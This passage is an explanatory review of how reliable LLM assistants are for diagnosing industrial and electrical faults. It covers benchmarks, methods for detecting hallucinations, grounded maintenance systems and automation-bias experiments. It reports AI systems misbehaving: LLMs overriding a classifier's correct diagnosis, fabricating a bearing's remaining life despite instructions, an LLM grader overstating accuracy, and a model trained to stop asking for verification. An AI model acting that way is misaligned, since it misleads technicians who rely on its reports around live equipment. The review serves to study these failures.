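Nobody asked the models for a probability, so these are not strictly confident errors. A model might have kept an old answer with only 40% confidence. But a technician can use a confidence figure as a warning only if it falls when the readings stop supporting the diagnosis. If a model picks its answer because the question looks like a familiar rule, its confidence probably comes from the same resemblance, which a reversed sign hardly changes. At the pumping station, the breaker's record might show that the current never reached the trip setting, which would suggest a fault in the breaker itself. An assistant that associates tripped breakers with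 failed windings could still diagnose a failed winding with its usual 95% confidence.

A technician can try this test on any diagnosis by reversing the decisive reading and asking again in a new conversation. If the diagnosis stays the same, the reading probably had little effect on it.

### What nine practitioners could answer

De Silva and colleagues gave 40 of the four-option questions to nine engineering practitioners without letting them look anything up. The practitioners averaged 45.0%, with scores from 25.0% to 67.5%. The 29 LLMs averaged 56.0% on the same questions, and seven scored higher than the best practitioner. The leading model correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that no practitioner got right. This is good evidence that LLMs hold maintenance knowledge that many people who work around such equipment lack. A technician working alone on a night shift could benefit from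 it.

The panel is too small and too general to show how the models compare with specialists. None of the nine was certified in diagnosing these faults, whereas the people who wrote the rules had 10 to 15 years of experience. The person with the highest score reported only "basic familiarity" with the field. The four practitioners who had worked with air-handling units or chillers averaged 41.9%, slightly below the average for the whole panel.

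The result of 10 out of 12 also overstates how well the models compare with practitioners, because De Silva and colleagues chose questions that the practitioners had gotten wrong. The comparison would favor the practitioners if it used only the 144 questions in the full set that no LLM answered correctly, since anyone who got a few of those right would outscore every model.

Guessing alone doesn't explain why all nine practitioners missed the same 12 questions. If nine people guess among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, so guessing would produce about three such questions in 40. The practitioners must often have had a reason to prefer a wrong option. They may have shared misconceptions, or the answer key may reflect one team's view of what to check first. The rule authors had labelled all 12 questions "entry-level". An expert who reviewed Mistral Large's explanation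 of the chiller answer gave it 10 out of 10, but said that "excess equipment is on" could also be right, since an oil heater is equipment that is on.

A multiple-choice test can show that a model often picks out a likely cause from a short list someone else has written, but at the pumping station the assistant has to produce that list itself.

### Sensors and failure modes

*FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on which sensor would reveal a given fault, and which fault a given sensor could reveal. Its 8,296 questions cover ten kinds of machine and are based on tables in an international standard. OpenAI's o1 did best on the 2,667 questions with a single right answer, scoring 60.4%, compared with about 28% for guessing. It scored 71% on generators and 57% on power transformers, but only 44% on electric motors.

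Three reliability engineers averaged 60.2% on a sample of the questions, about the same as o1. But the engineers could answer "don't know", and Constantinides and colleagues left those questions out of the engineers' scores. A fourth engineer chose that option on 22 of the 40 questions in one quiz. The models did not abstain in this way, a difference that matters near dangerous equipment but can't be seen in the averages.

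Rewording the questions and relabelling the options lowered o1's accuracy by 11 or 16 points (the paper gives both figures). Much of the drop came from answers in which o1 chose both the right option and a wrong one. These rose from 11.2% to 23.6% of all answers. The marking counts them as errors, although naming two candidate faults is often sensible in a real diagnosis. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) later reported stable results on the original and reworded questions when software gave the model's inputs and answers a fixed structure. The sensitivity to rewording therefore depends partly on how software presents the question to the model.

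Constantinides and colleagues also measured how many answer options a model had to keep to include the right one about 90% of the time. Mistral Large, the best of the 14 models tested this way, had to keep an average of three, on questions with two to five options. A technician who wanted that much assurance would still have to consider most of the options.

When the questions had ten options, o1's accuracy fell to 5.7%, which is worse than picking one option at random. The models could choose several options but scored only if they chose the right one alone. On average, o1 chose 3.7 options, and these included the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 37% for the same number picked at random. Mistral Large was also close to chance. The models had answered more than half the questions correctly when there were fewer options, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large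 drop. Some of the added options may also have been right, so this result is a poor measure of the models' knowledge.

### Assistants with tools and manuals

Kim's LLMs frequently overrode a classifier's correct diagnosis. *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026) gives the LLM a strict rule for using its tools. The LLM first calls a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible faults in a simulated chemical plant. If one fault has a probability of at least 95%, the LLM reports it. Otherwise, the LLM calls a group of networks trained on different parts of the data and reports the alternatives as well.

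On one sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash named fault 15 as the most likely, with a probability of about 30%, followed by fault 21 at 29% and fault 9 at 12%. It advised the operator to check for signs of all three. The true fault was one of the two alternatives, so the answer earned half a mark. If the model had answered only "fault 15", it would have directed the operator to the wrong fault.

Liang and Sin tested ten LLMs on 100 samples, half of them chosen because the diagnosis was uncertain. GPT-4o mini did about as well as the larger GPT-4o, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, both large open models, did poorly. Liang and Sin conclude that reliable tool use and attention to uncertainty matter more than size. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it is a good reason not to choose an assistant by size alone. No model scored above about 83%,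 even with perfect tool use, because the LLMs could only report the networks' results.

This design protects the operator only if the network's confidence is reliable. When the network is 97% sure of the wrong fault, the LLM has instructions to write a short, confident report about it. Liang and Sin's measures do not report such cases separately, and another LLM graded the reports, not an operator. Liang and Sin also point out that many critical chemical plants keep their control networks off the internet, so these plants could not use the commercial models that did best.

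Giving an LLM extracts from a manual can also make its diagnoses less accurate. Lukens and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 oper operator complaints, each based on one of the 224 fault codes in a 1998 US Army truck manual. They then had GPT-3.5, already an old model, list codes that might explain each complaint. Its list included the right code 69.6% of the time without the manual's text, but only 57.3% to 64.3% of the time with extracts from it. A plain text search without an LLM reached 86.3%.

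The search had an advantage because GPT-4.1 had written the complaints from the manual and sometimes reused its words. GPT-3.5 did better when the wording differed. For example, it matched a temperature gauge rising into the red zone to "engine overheats", which the search missed. A current model would probably score higher, but adding extracts may still cause errors. In about 17% of cases, the search and the LLM alone were both right while at least two of the three versions with extracts were wrong, apparently because of irrelevant pages.

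Lukens and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade the lists. It judged that 86.3% of the lists the LLM had made alone contained the right code, but only 69.6% did. A supplier who relied on that grader would have reported fewer than half of the errors.

### Electrical work

For the broadest electrical test, EPRI (2026), a power-industry research institute, had 94 experts write and review questions in 35 areas of power engineering. Leading models scored 83% to 86% on multiple choice. Accuracy fell by about 27 points on open-ended questions, and the top models scored 46% to 71% on expert-level ones. Web search added only two to four points. If DiagnosticIQ's leading model had a similar 27-point fall without answer options, it would score below 50%. EPRI's results are already becoming dated, however. GPT-5 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second in the first round, according to E&E News' *Advanced AI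 fails test on grid knowledge*, and newer versions of both have since come out.

AI does much better at electrical calculations when it has all the data. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) had AI agents calculate fault currents, size cables and choose settings for protection relays, the devices that tell breakers when to open. A program recalculated each result and checked it against engineering limits. The strongest agents scored near the maximum, though cheaper and open models still made substantial errors. Trashchenkov excluded the agents' explanations from the score because a relay setting can come with a persuasive explanation and still make the wrong breaker open. A technician who read only the explanation would not notice the error. When every agent failed a task, the mistake was sometimes in the task or the checking program.

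Tests on wiring rules are harder to find. The closest is *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong AEC Industry* (2026), which tested 12 LLMs. Commercial models got 80% to 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but the models' accuracy on open questions was only about 50% to 70%, and experts found major problems in most of those answers. In *Ai and 7671*, a discussion on an engineering institution's forum, a contributor describes an AI-written report on Britain's wiring rules that looked clear and factual to a layman but quoted different editions of the rules. This is one anecdote, but only someone with the current edition open would catch such an error.

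Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models can write or check an isolation procedure for mains equipment. The closest published work is on small microcontroller boards. Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ElecSafety*, asked six small open models whether a proposed connection was safe, hazardous or impossible to judge from the information given. For example, a 9-volt supply is within the limits of one Arduino board but far above the 5.5-volt maximum of another.

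The best result was 69.5%, from a model given the manufacturer's limits. Without those limits, the six models averaged 41% to 45%, less than the 48% they would have scored by answering "hazardous" every time. Even the best setup was unreliable when a decisive fact was missing and the right answer was "cannot determine". The explanations were worse than the labels, with only 29 of a sample of 216 applying the manufacturer's limits properly. The most common failure was picking the wrong limit. These models are far weaker than the leading ones, so the scores don't show how a current assistant would perform. But a test would need the same three possible answers to show whether an assistant can tell when it has no grounds to call a terminal box dead.

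### Drawings, readings and consequences

In nearly all these tests, the question gives accurate information, and usually enough of it to find the answer, but a technician often has to work from a drawing that may be out of date. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) points out that many exam questions for US reactor operators depend on a figure, so a text-only test leaves out the questions that involve reading one. Even an exam that includes the figures supplies correct ones. DiagnosticIQ gives some idea of how much missing context can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.8 points when De Silva and colleagues removed the short equipment description from each question, although the description contained little more than what such a machine does.

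Most tests also leave out bad readings. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) uses 9,022 simulated episodes on a 90,000-volt network, partly because detailed public recordings of real faults are scarce. Its clean reference case leaves out errors in the current and voltage transformers, missing channels and disturbances that are not faults. A faulty current transformer was one of the three remaining explanations for the trip at the pumping station, so a tool tested only on clean data would not have been tested on that possibility. The framework then varies conditions such as measurement quality one at a time, and testers of AI assistants could do the same.

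The tests also leave out time pressure. Each model receives a complete question, but a technician on shift who needs to restart a pump may type only half the symptoms, leave out the reading that took longest to get, and act on the first plausible reply.

The scoring also ignores most of the consequences of acting on an answer. De Silva and colleagues estimated the savings from each model's right answers, using figures that the rule authors had attached to the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher estimated savings than Claude Opus 4.6, despite fewer right answers, because more of them concerned expensive faults. But a wrong answer counted as zero savings, never as a loss. Yang and colleagues, whose test is explicitly about safety, gave the same mark for calling a hazardous connection safe as for calling a safe one hazardous, although only the first mistake could destroy the board.

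## Experiments on finding unsupported claims before anyone acts on them

A technician at a tripped breaker has to judge a single new answer from the assistant, but test scores only cover its past answers. Researchers have tried several ways to find unsupported claims in a new answer. Some ask the model the same question again, and some trace each claim to a document or a reading. Others have another program make the diagnosis, so the LLM only has to explain it.

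### Asking the same question ten times

An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to a repeated question vary. If it has little basis for an answer, the meaning tends to change along with the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test:

1. Ask the question ten times, in separate runs.
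2. Put answers that mean the same thing in one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model checks.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups. It is zero if all ten answers agree, and it rises as they scatter.

Suppose the assistant at the pumping station blames the winding in six runs, the cable in three and a bearing in one. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits

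and a supplier could have the software warn the technician whenever the figure exceeds, say, 1 bit.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, on six open models and five sets of questions, from trivia to biology. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that treated every wording as a different answer and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. For longer texts, they split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared fresh answers with the original claim. A diagnosis several sentences long could go through the same procedure.

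The grouping sometimes raises false alarms. When one answer gave only the year a television service launched and others gave the full date, the software counted a disagreement. The same could happen if one answer said "bearing" and another said "drive-end bearing".

A worse limitation is that the method detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't help when a model has learned something false and repeats it. For example, a model might repeat a plausible but false rule such as "The breaker has tripped, so the box is dead" in ten answers out of ten, and the semantic entropy would be zero.

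### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a wrong answer "self-consistent" if 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy is bound to do badly on such errors, because it measures how much the samples vary in meaning. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which the definition doesn't explain. The AUROC of a probe of the model's activations, trained on a different set of questions, fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

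Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller models did, but about as many that repeated. So as models improve, asking again will probably expose a smaller share of their remaining mistakes. For one small model, LLaMA 3 8B, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of hallucinations were identical in all ten runs.

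On hard questions, agreement among a model's repeated answers can be weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Its error rate over all the questions was about 52%, so keeping only the high-agreement answers barely helped. Doing so helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, reducing the error rate from 42% to 28%.

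GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the course participants didn't record which versions they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version and again found that agreement was higher but accuracy was not.

Current models usually reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of this on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which a model was right less than half the time fell from about 37% to 14%. A reasoning model therefore gives better advice, but its remaining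 errors are harder to expose by asking again.

Althoubi also found that, in the smaller model, a high internal probability for the answer pointed to a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A supplier who switched reasoning on and kept the old warning threshold could flag the right answers and pass the wrong ones.

Long answers bring a further problem, because a model builds on what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models against the web. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first false claim in the run, so the detector flagged them less strongly. They also outnumbered those first false claims by nearly four to one across all four models and about two to one in the largest. If the assistant wrongly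 writes that the winding has failed, its next sentences about burnt insulation and a replacement motor may all fit that diagnosis, so the diagnosis itself is the claim most worth checking.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) therefore measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the text of the first model's answer, and uses the result to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model. On a broad knowledge test, this method scored 0.80 on a measure of how much of the stronger model's advantage is recovered, compared with 0.55 for using the first model's own uncertainty.

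Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Adding a second model's activations to their probe raised its AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors from 0.73 to 0.83.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their errors matched.

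Tan and colleagues counted every question on which Qwen repeated an error, including those that Llama got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model helps mainly when it can answer correctly. If neither model can, both may well give the same wrong answer. At the pumping station, neither has any information about how somebody rewired the heater.

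### Tying each claim to a source

Provenance is the record of which document, reading or calculation supports a claim. Checking it takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. Attach a source to each one, such as a manual page, a log entry or a sensor reading.
3. Check that the source exists and contains the passage or number.
4. Check that the passage implies the claim.
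5. Check that the source describes this machine as it is today.

An answer can fail at step 4 even when its citation is real. Suppose the assistant writes "The winding has failed" and cites page 42 of the breaker manual, which explains that the flag means the current exceeded the trip setting. That page supports the claim that the breaker detected an overcurrent, but it doesn't establish that the winding failed, because a jammed impeller or a damaged cable would set the same flag.

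Failures at step 5 are harder to spot. Suppose the assistant accurately quotes a manual that says flag 7 means "overload". The manual covers revision B of the breaker, but the one on the wall is revision C, on which flag 7 means "ground fault". The US rule on resetting breakers is less strict after an overload, so the mix-up could lead someone to restore power to a faulty circuit. Reading the breaker's nameplate would prevent this mistake, but software that compares the answer with the manual would not catch it.

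At the pumping station, the drawing is the right one for the pump but doesn't show the rewired heater. A claim that the box has one supply would therefore pass the first four steps and fail only when checked against the actual wiring.

### Checking answers against maintenance records

*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) builds several of these checks into a system that answers questions about industrial machines. One program summarises each sensor's readings over a period before the event and adds the maintenance history. Another supplies a map linking 63 failure modes to the sensors that would reveal them and the repairs that would fix them. The LLM may use only this evidence and must name the records behind its answer. A checking program then compares those references with the stored records, and a "safety gate" sends any answer that fails the check to a person.

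The results for GPT-4o mini, an older model, show how much a valid reference can leave open.

| | LLM alone | LLM with sensor records | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| References that match the evidence | 47% | 62% | 89% |
| Explanations that follow from the evidence | 8% | 23% | 72% |
| Individual claims that the evidence supports | 12% | 25% | 67% |

The full system's references were valid 89% of the time, but the evidence supported only about two thirds of its claims. With Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 89% and 74%. Some of the gap may come from the automatic checks, which can reject a sound explanation. Still, a buyer who asked only whether the references were genuine would greatly overestimate how many of the system's claims were supported.

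Ten experts also rated answers to 22 questions without knowing which system had produced them. They found severe overclaims in 28% of the LLM's answers and 2% of the full system's. The LLM alone lacked the sensor records, so part of the improvement probably comes simply from having the data. The sample is also small. Even if 22 independent answers contained no severe overclaims, the true rate could be as high as 13%.

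Accuracy on "what if" questions, such as how a repair would change the risk of failure, rose from 45% to 88%. But Shyalika and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched a statistical risk model's, and only the full system had access to that model. The result shows that the LLM reports the risk model's answers fairly reliably, but not that those answers are correct for the machine.

The experts approved the reference answers under what Shyalika and colleagues call a "closed-world assumption", which treats anything absent from the records as nonexistent. If the records omitted the second supply to the pump's heater, an answer that overlooked it could pass every check. The published tests use only stored data, and a trial with operators is still in preparation.

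IBM's Condition Insight Agent is already in use. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of it on about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites. Conventional programs turn work orders, meter readings, alerts and known failure modes into a packet of facts. The LLM receives only this packet and writes a summary with recommendations. It also rates the asset as "normal", "needs attention" or "not enough data". Fixed rules produce a separate rating, and the system compares the two.

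The system labeled a substantial share of the assets "not enough data", which is a good sign in a tool of this kind. Staff overrode it mostly because they knew something about the site or about planned changes that wasn't in the records. Practitioners estimate that gathering the same evidence by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes per asset. The system takes 15 to 30 seconds, although a person still has to check the result.

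O'Donncha and colleagues measured how often the summaries contained unsupported statements. The rate was 21.4% when the LLM received the raw records and 0.3% when it received the packet instead, under the same instructions. Stricter instructions raised agreement with the rule-based rating from 70% to 91%, though the rate of unsupported statements also rose slightly, to 0.8%.

These percentages come from another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, which compared each statement with the packet. A true statement drawn from the raw records could count as unsupported if the packet left it out, which may inflate the 21.4%. The 0.3% may be too low, because a statement counted as unsupported only if it got the lowest of three marks for factual support. If the packet contained another pump's work orders by mistake, an accurate summary of them would still score perfectly. O'Donncha and colleagues do not report how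 often technicians later found the faults the system described.

### Leaving the diagnosis to another program

If a conventional program makes the diagnosis, the LLM has fewer opportunities to invent one. An intermediate program gives GPT-4 the diagnosis from Argonne's PRO-AID, the equations that no longer balance, and the sensors each equation depends on. In the thermocouple trial in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) asked GPT-4 why the system had ruled out the other faults. It replied that each would have unbalanced a different set of equations. An operator can check this reply against PRO-AID's table of faults.

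The separation was incomplete, because when operators asked about a single sensor, GPT-4 interpreted the statistics itself. For a thermocouple that was working properly, it described a rising average and increasingly scattered readings, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but the description gave little reason to believe it. A supplier who promises that the LLM "only explains" has to enforce this for every kind of question users can ask.

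Dave and colleagues tested one artificial fault and give no error rates. PRO-AID calculates some unmeasured temperatures from neighbouring sensors, so a fault in those sensors can make the calculated values wrong too. GPT-4 would explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one.

### Checking a diagnosis against machine physics

A ball in a bearing produces a small shock each time it rolls over a damaged spot. The shape of the bearing and the speed of the shaft determine how often this happens. In one test bearing at 1,500 revolutions per minute, damage to the outer ring produces 76.3 shocks per second and damage to the inner ring produces 123.7. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to name the fault and estimate this frequency. If the network names the outer ring but estimates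 110 shocks per second, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the software can refer the case to a person.

On the larger of two sets of laboratory recordings, the network diagnosed a fault 18,032 times and named the wrong condition 230 times. The error rate was 0.03% when the estimated shock rate was within 5 shocks per second of the theoretical value, and 15.3% when it was more than 20 shocks per second away. The network's ordinary confidence distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses slightly better overall, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.970 for the frequency check. The frequency check is more useful for finding confident errors. Among diagnoses with more than 99% confidence, 14 were wrong, and 7 of those had an estimate more than 10 shocks per second from the theoretical value. An expert would have had to review 905 confident diagnoses to find those seven, and would have missed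 the other seven.

This check isn't fully independent, because the network that diagnoses the bearing also estimates the frequency. It does so from 16 milliseconds of vibration, about long enough for a single shock from the outer ring. When the network overlooks damage, it tends to call the bearing healthy and give a frequency that fits a healthy one. It missed 182 damaged bearing samples this way, and the check can't flag them. With a four-second recording, an engineer could use standard methods to measure the frequency to within about a quarter of a shock per second. That would be an independent test, though it would still depend on having the right bearing type on record.

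An LLM then turns each result into a report. Although the LLM had detailed instructions not to make unsupported claims, 12% of 200 reports contained at least one, and some included a made-up figure for the bearing's remaining life. After the LLM was trained further on suitable examples, the share fell to 2%.

During training, Chen and colleagues also marked a report down if it asked for further verification when the evidence was strong. As a side effect, the model learned to stop asking. This may be reasonable for scheduling a bearing replacement, but it would be dangerous in an assistant that advises on electrical isolation, which should always ask for the voltage test.

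### Letting an LLM review a classifier

*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* gives the LLM more power by letting it overrule a simple statistical classifier. The classifier proposes a fault, and the LLM reviews the proposal together with charts of the machine's vibration. If the two agree and at least one is confident enough, the system accepts the diagnosis. If they disagree, the system accepts the LLM's diagnosis only if the LLM's confidence is above a threshold and exceeds the classifier's by a set margin. All other cases go to a person.

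Accuracy rose from 67.1% for the classifier alone to 95.7% for the combination. The system also corrects its confidence by temperature scaling, dividing the model's raw scores by a constant fitted on separate cases, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.188 to 0.041. But the test set held only about 210 cases, and the classifier was a weak starting point, since a small neural network reached 79.3% without any LLM. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* describes its data as simulated in one place and as coming from a real industrial environment in another, so it is unclear how well the result would hold in a plant.

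The design has two weaknesses with confident errors. It calculates the LLM's confidence from repeated sampling, so an error that the LLM repeats every time gets the highest possible score. The LLM is also given the classifier's diagnosis before producing its own, so their agreement isn't independent evidence, yet the system reports the higher of the two confidences when they agree. A buyer should ask how often the LLM overturns correct diagnoses, since the LLMs in Kim's tests often ignored a correct classifier.

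### A labelled answer to the feeder question

The table shows how the assistant at the pumping station could have separated the claims in its reply. In this example, the assistant has the technician's message, the breaker manual and the station's drawing. The format is only an illustration, and no one has tested it.

| Claim | Label | Basis | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breaker has tripped and its overcurrent flag is set. | Measured | The technician's reading of the breaker | Download the breaker's stored event record |
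| On this breaker, the flag means that the detected current exceeded the trip setting. | Documented | The page on flags in the breaker manual | Compare the model and revision on the nameplate with those in the manual |
| A failed winding is the most likely cause. A damaged cable, a seized bearing or a faulty current transformer would also fit. | Inferred | The flag and general knowledge of motors | Compare the breaker's record with an upstream meter. If the overcurrent was real, isolate the motor, prove it dead, and measure the insulation of the motor and the cable separately |
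| The drawing shows one supply to the terminal box. | Documented | The station drawing and its date | Trace the wiring on site |
| The terminal box is dead. | Unverifiable | Nothing the assistant has | Isolate and lock off every supply, then test every conductor with a voltage detector, checking the detector before and after |

A percentage belongs only in the third row, where it would help the technician decide what to test first. In the last row, "unverifiable" means the assistant can't verify the claim. The technician can check it with the procedure in the last column.

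The wording of the fourth row matters because an LLM shortening an answer could easily turn "The drawing shows one supply", which is true, into "The box has one supply", which is false.

An LLM that assigns its own labels could also call a guess a measurement. A supplier could guard against this with simple rules in software outside the model. The software would accept "measured" only for a claim that points to an actual reading, and "documented" only if the cited passage implies the claim. It would mark any statement that equipment is dead or safe to touch as unverifiable, whatever label the LLM chose.

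The label on a voltage reading should also give the time, since somebody may have removed a lock after the test.

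## Experiments with people who receive a wrong diagnosis

A label that marks a claim as unverifiable protects a technician only if it changes what the technician does next. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond to faulty automated advice, mostly with systems much simpler than an LLM. They call the tendency to accept automated advice without properly weighing other evidence "automation bias". It can lead to commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice, like a technician who reaches into the terminal box because the assistant wrongly reported it dead. It can also lead to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the automation didn't report it, like a technician who never looks for a second supply because the assistant didn't mention one.

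### A false diagnosis after a run of correct ones

The experiments closest to fault-finding in a plant come from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues published a series between 2008 and 2012. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. When a valve jammed or leaked, or a sensor failed, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the fault, and the student ordered a repair. A wrong order left the fault in place, and the student had to keep the system stable by hand. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so checking the aid took time from other work.

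The students could check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. They logged the clicks to measure what share of those readings a student opened before ordering the repair.

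*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 students used an automated aid to diagnose faults. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two more, one with 56 students, including 14 who had no aid, and one with 88. All the students had first spent hours learning to diagnose the faults without help. The researchers warned those with the aid that it could be wrong and told them to check it. The aid then gave several correct diagnoses before a false one.

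| Experiment | Students with an aid | Correct diagnoses before the false one | Followed the false diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 11 | 17 (74%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | 42 | 18 | 18 (43%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, 88 students: no earlier false diagnosis | 44 | 5 or 20 | 9 (20%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, 88 students: one earlier false diagnosis | 44 | 5 or 20 | 2 (5%) |

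Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for a trained student to find it. But 43% of the students who had the aid's answer did not find the real fault.

The rates vary too much to apply any one of them to a plant. They ranged from 20% to 75% in the laboratory's earlier studies, according to *Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the 88-student experiment.

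Students checked less when checking took more work. In the 56-student experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to operate part of the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the repair itself were the most likely to skip those active steps, though they usually still opened the readings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Proving a terminal box dead is an active check that takes far more effort than clicking on a reading.

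### Looking without seeing

In the 56-student experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the readings that refuted it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis.

In the 88-student experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six hadn't opened every necessary reading. Four of the other five couldn't correctly recall what they had looked at. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed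 it anyway.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The questions came after the decision, so some students may have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it to fit their choice. Either way, showing people the raw readings wasn't enough. A supplier also can't assume that a technician checked the assistant's answer against the wiring diagram just because a log shows that the technician opened the diagram.

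### Why missed alarms didn't make people check diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues tested whether seeing the aid fail during training would make students more careful. For about half the students, the aid failed to report two of the ten training faults. The others only heard that failures were possible. In the main session, the aid missed two faults and then gave the false diagnosis.

Seeing missed alarms made students watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of the students who had seen missed alarms overlooked it, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. At the next missed fault, the rates were nearly equal (18% and 22%) because the second group had by then also seen the aid fail.

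But the students who had seen missed alarms didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more than the others did. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and roughly the same share of each followed the false diagnosis. According to Bahner and colleagues, the students who had seen missed alarms trusted the aid's alarms less but still trusted its diagnoses, because in training it had sometimes missed a fault but had never named the wrong one. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system any more closely between alarms.

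With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on checking. The explanation is still plausible, and the students deserve some credit for drawing the conclusion their experience supported. A technician who catches an AI assistant quoting the wrong manual might likewise start checking its quotations but still trust it about which circuits are dead. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function people will rely on.

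### What people gain when the aid is right

In the 56-student experiment, students with an aid correctly identified nearly 100% of the ordinary faults, compared with about 91% for those without one. The students with an aid also worked faster and reported less mental effort.

These figures give a rough idea of how often an aid can be wrong before it does more harm than good. It gained about 9 percentage points on the faults it diagnosed correctly and lost about 36 on the one it got wrong. If e is the aid's error rate, the two balance when

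9 × (1 − e) = 36 × e

which gives e = 0.2. An aid that is wrong less than one time in five would therefore raise the number of correct diagnoses, assuming people trusted it as much as these students did. But suppose mistakes on the cases the aid gets wrong do 100 times as much harm, as they might if those cases involve an unexpected live supply. The aid then has to be wrong less than about once in 400 times.

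*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of a wrong aid and a missing one. Participants used an aid in another process-control simulation until they depended on it. The aid then disappeared without warning for one group and gave wrong advice to another. A correct aid had made diagnosis faster and more accurate. Losing it slowed participants down and modestly reduced their accuracy, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When an assistant has no good basis for a diagnosis, giving none is therefore probably less harmful than guessing, although it still does some harm.

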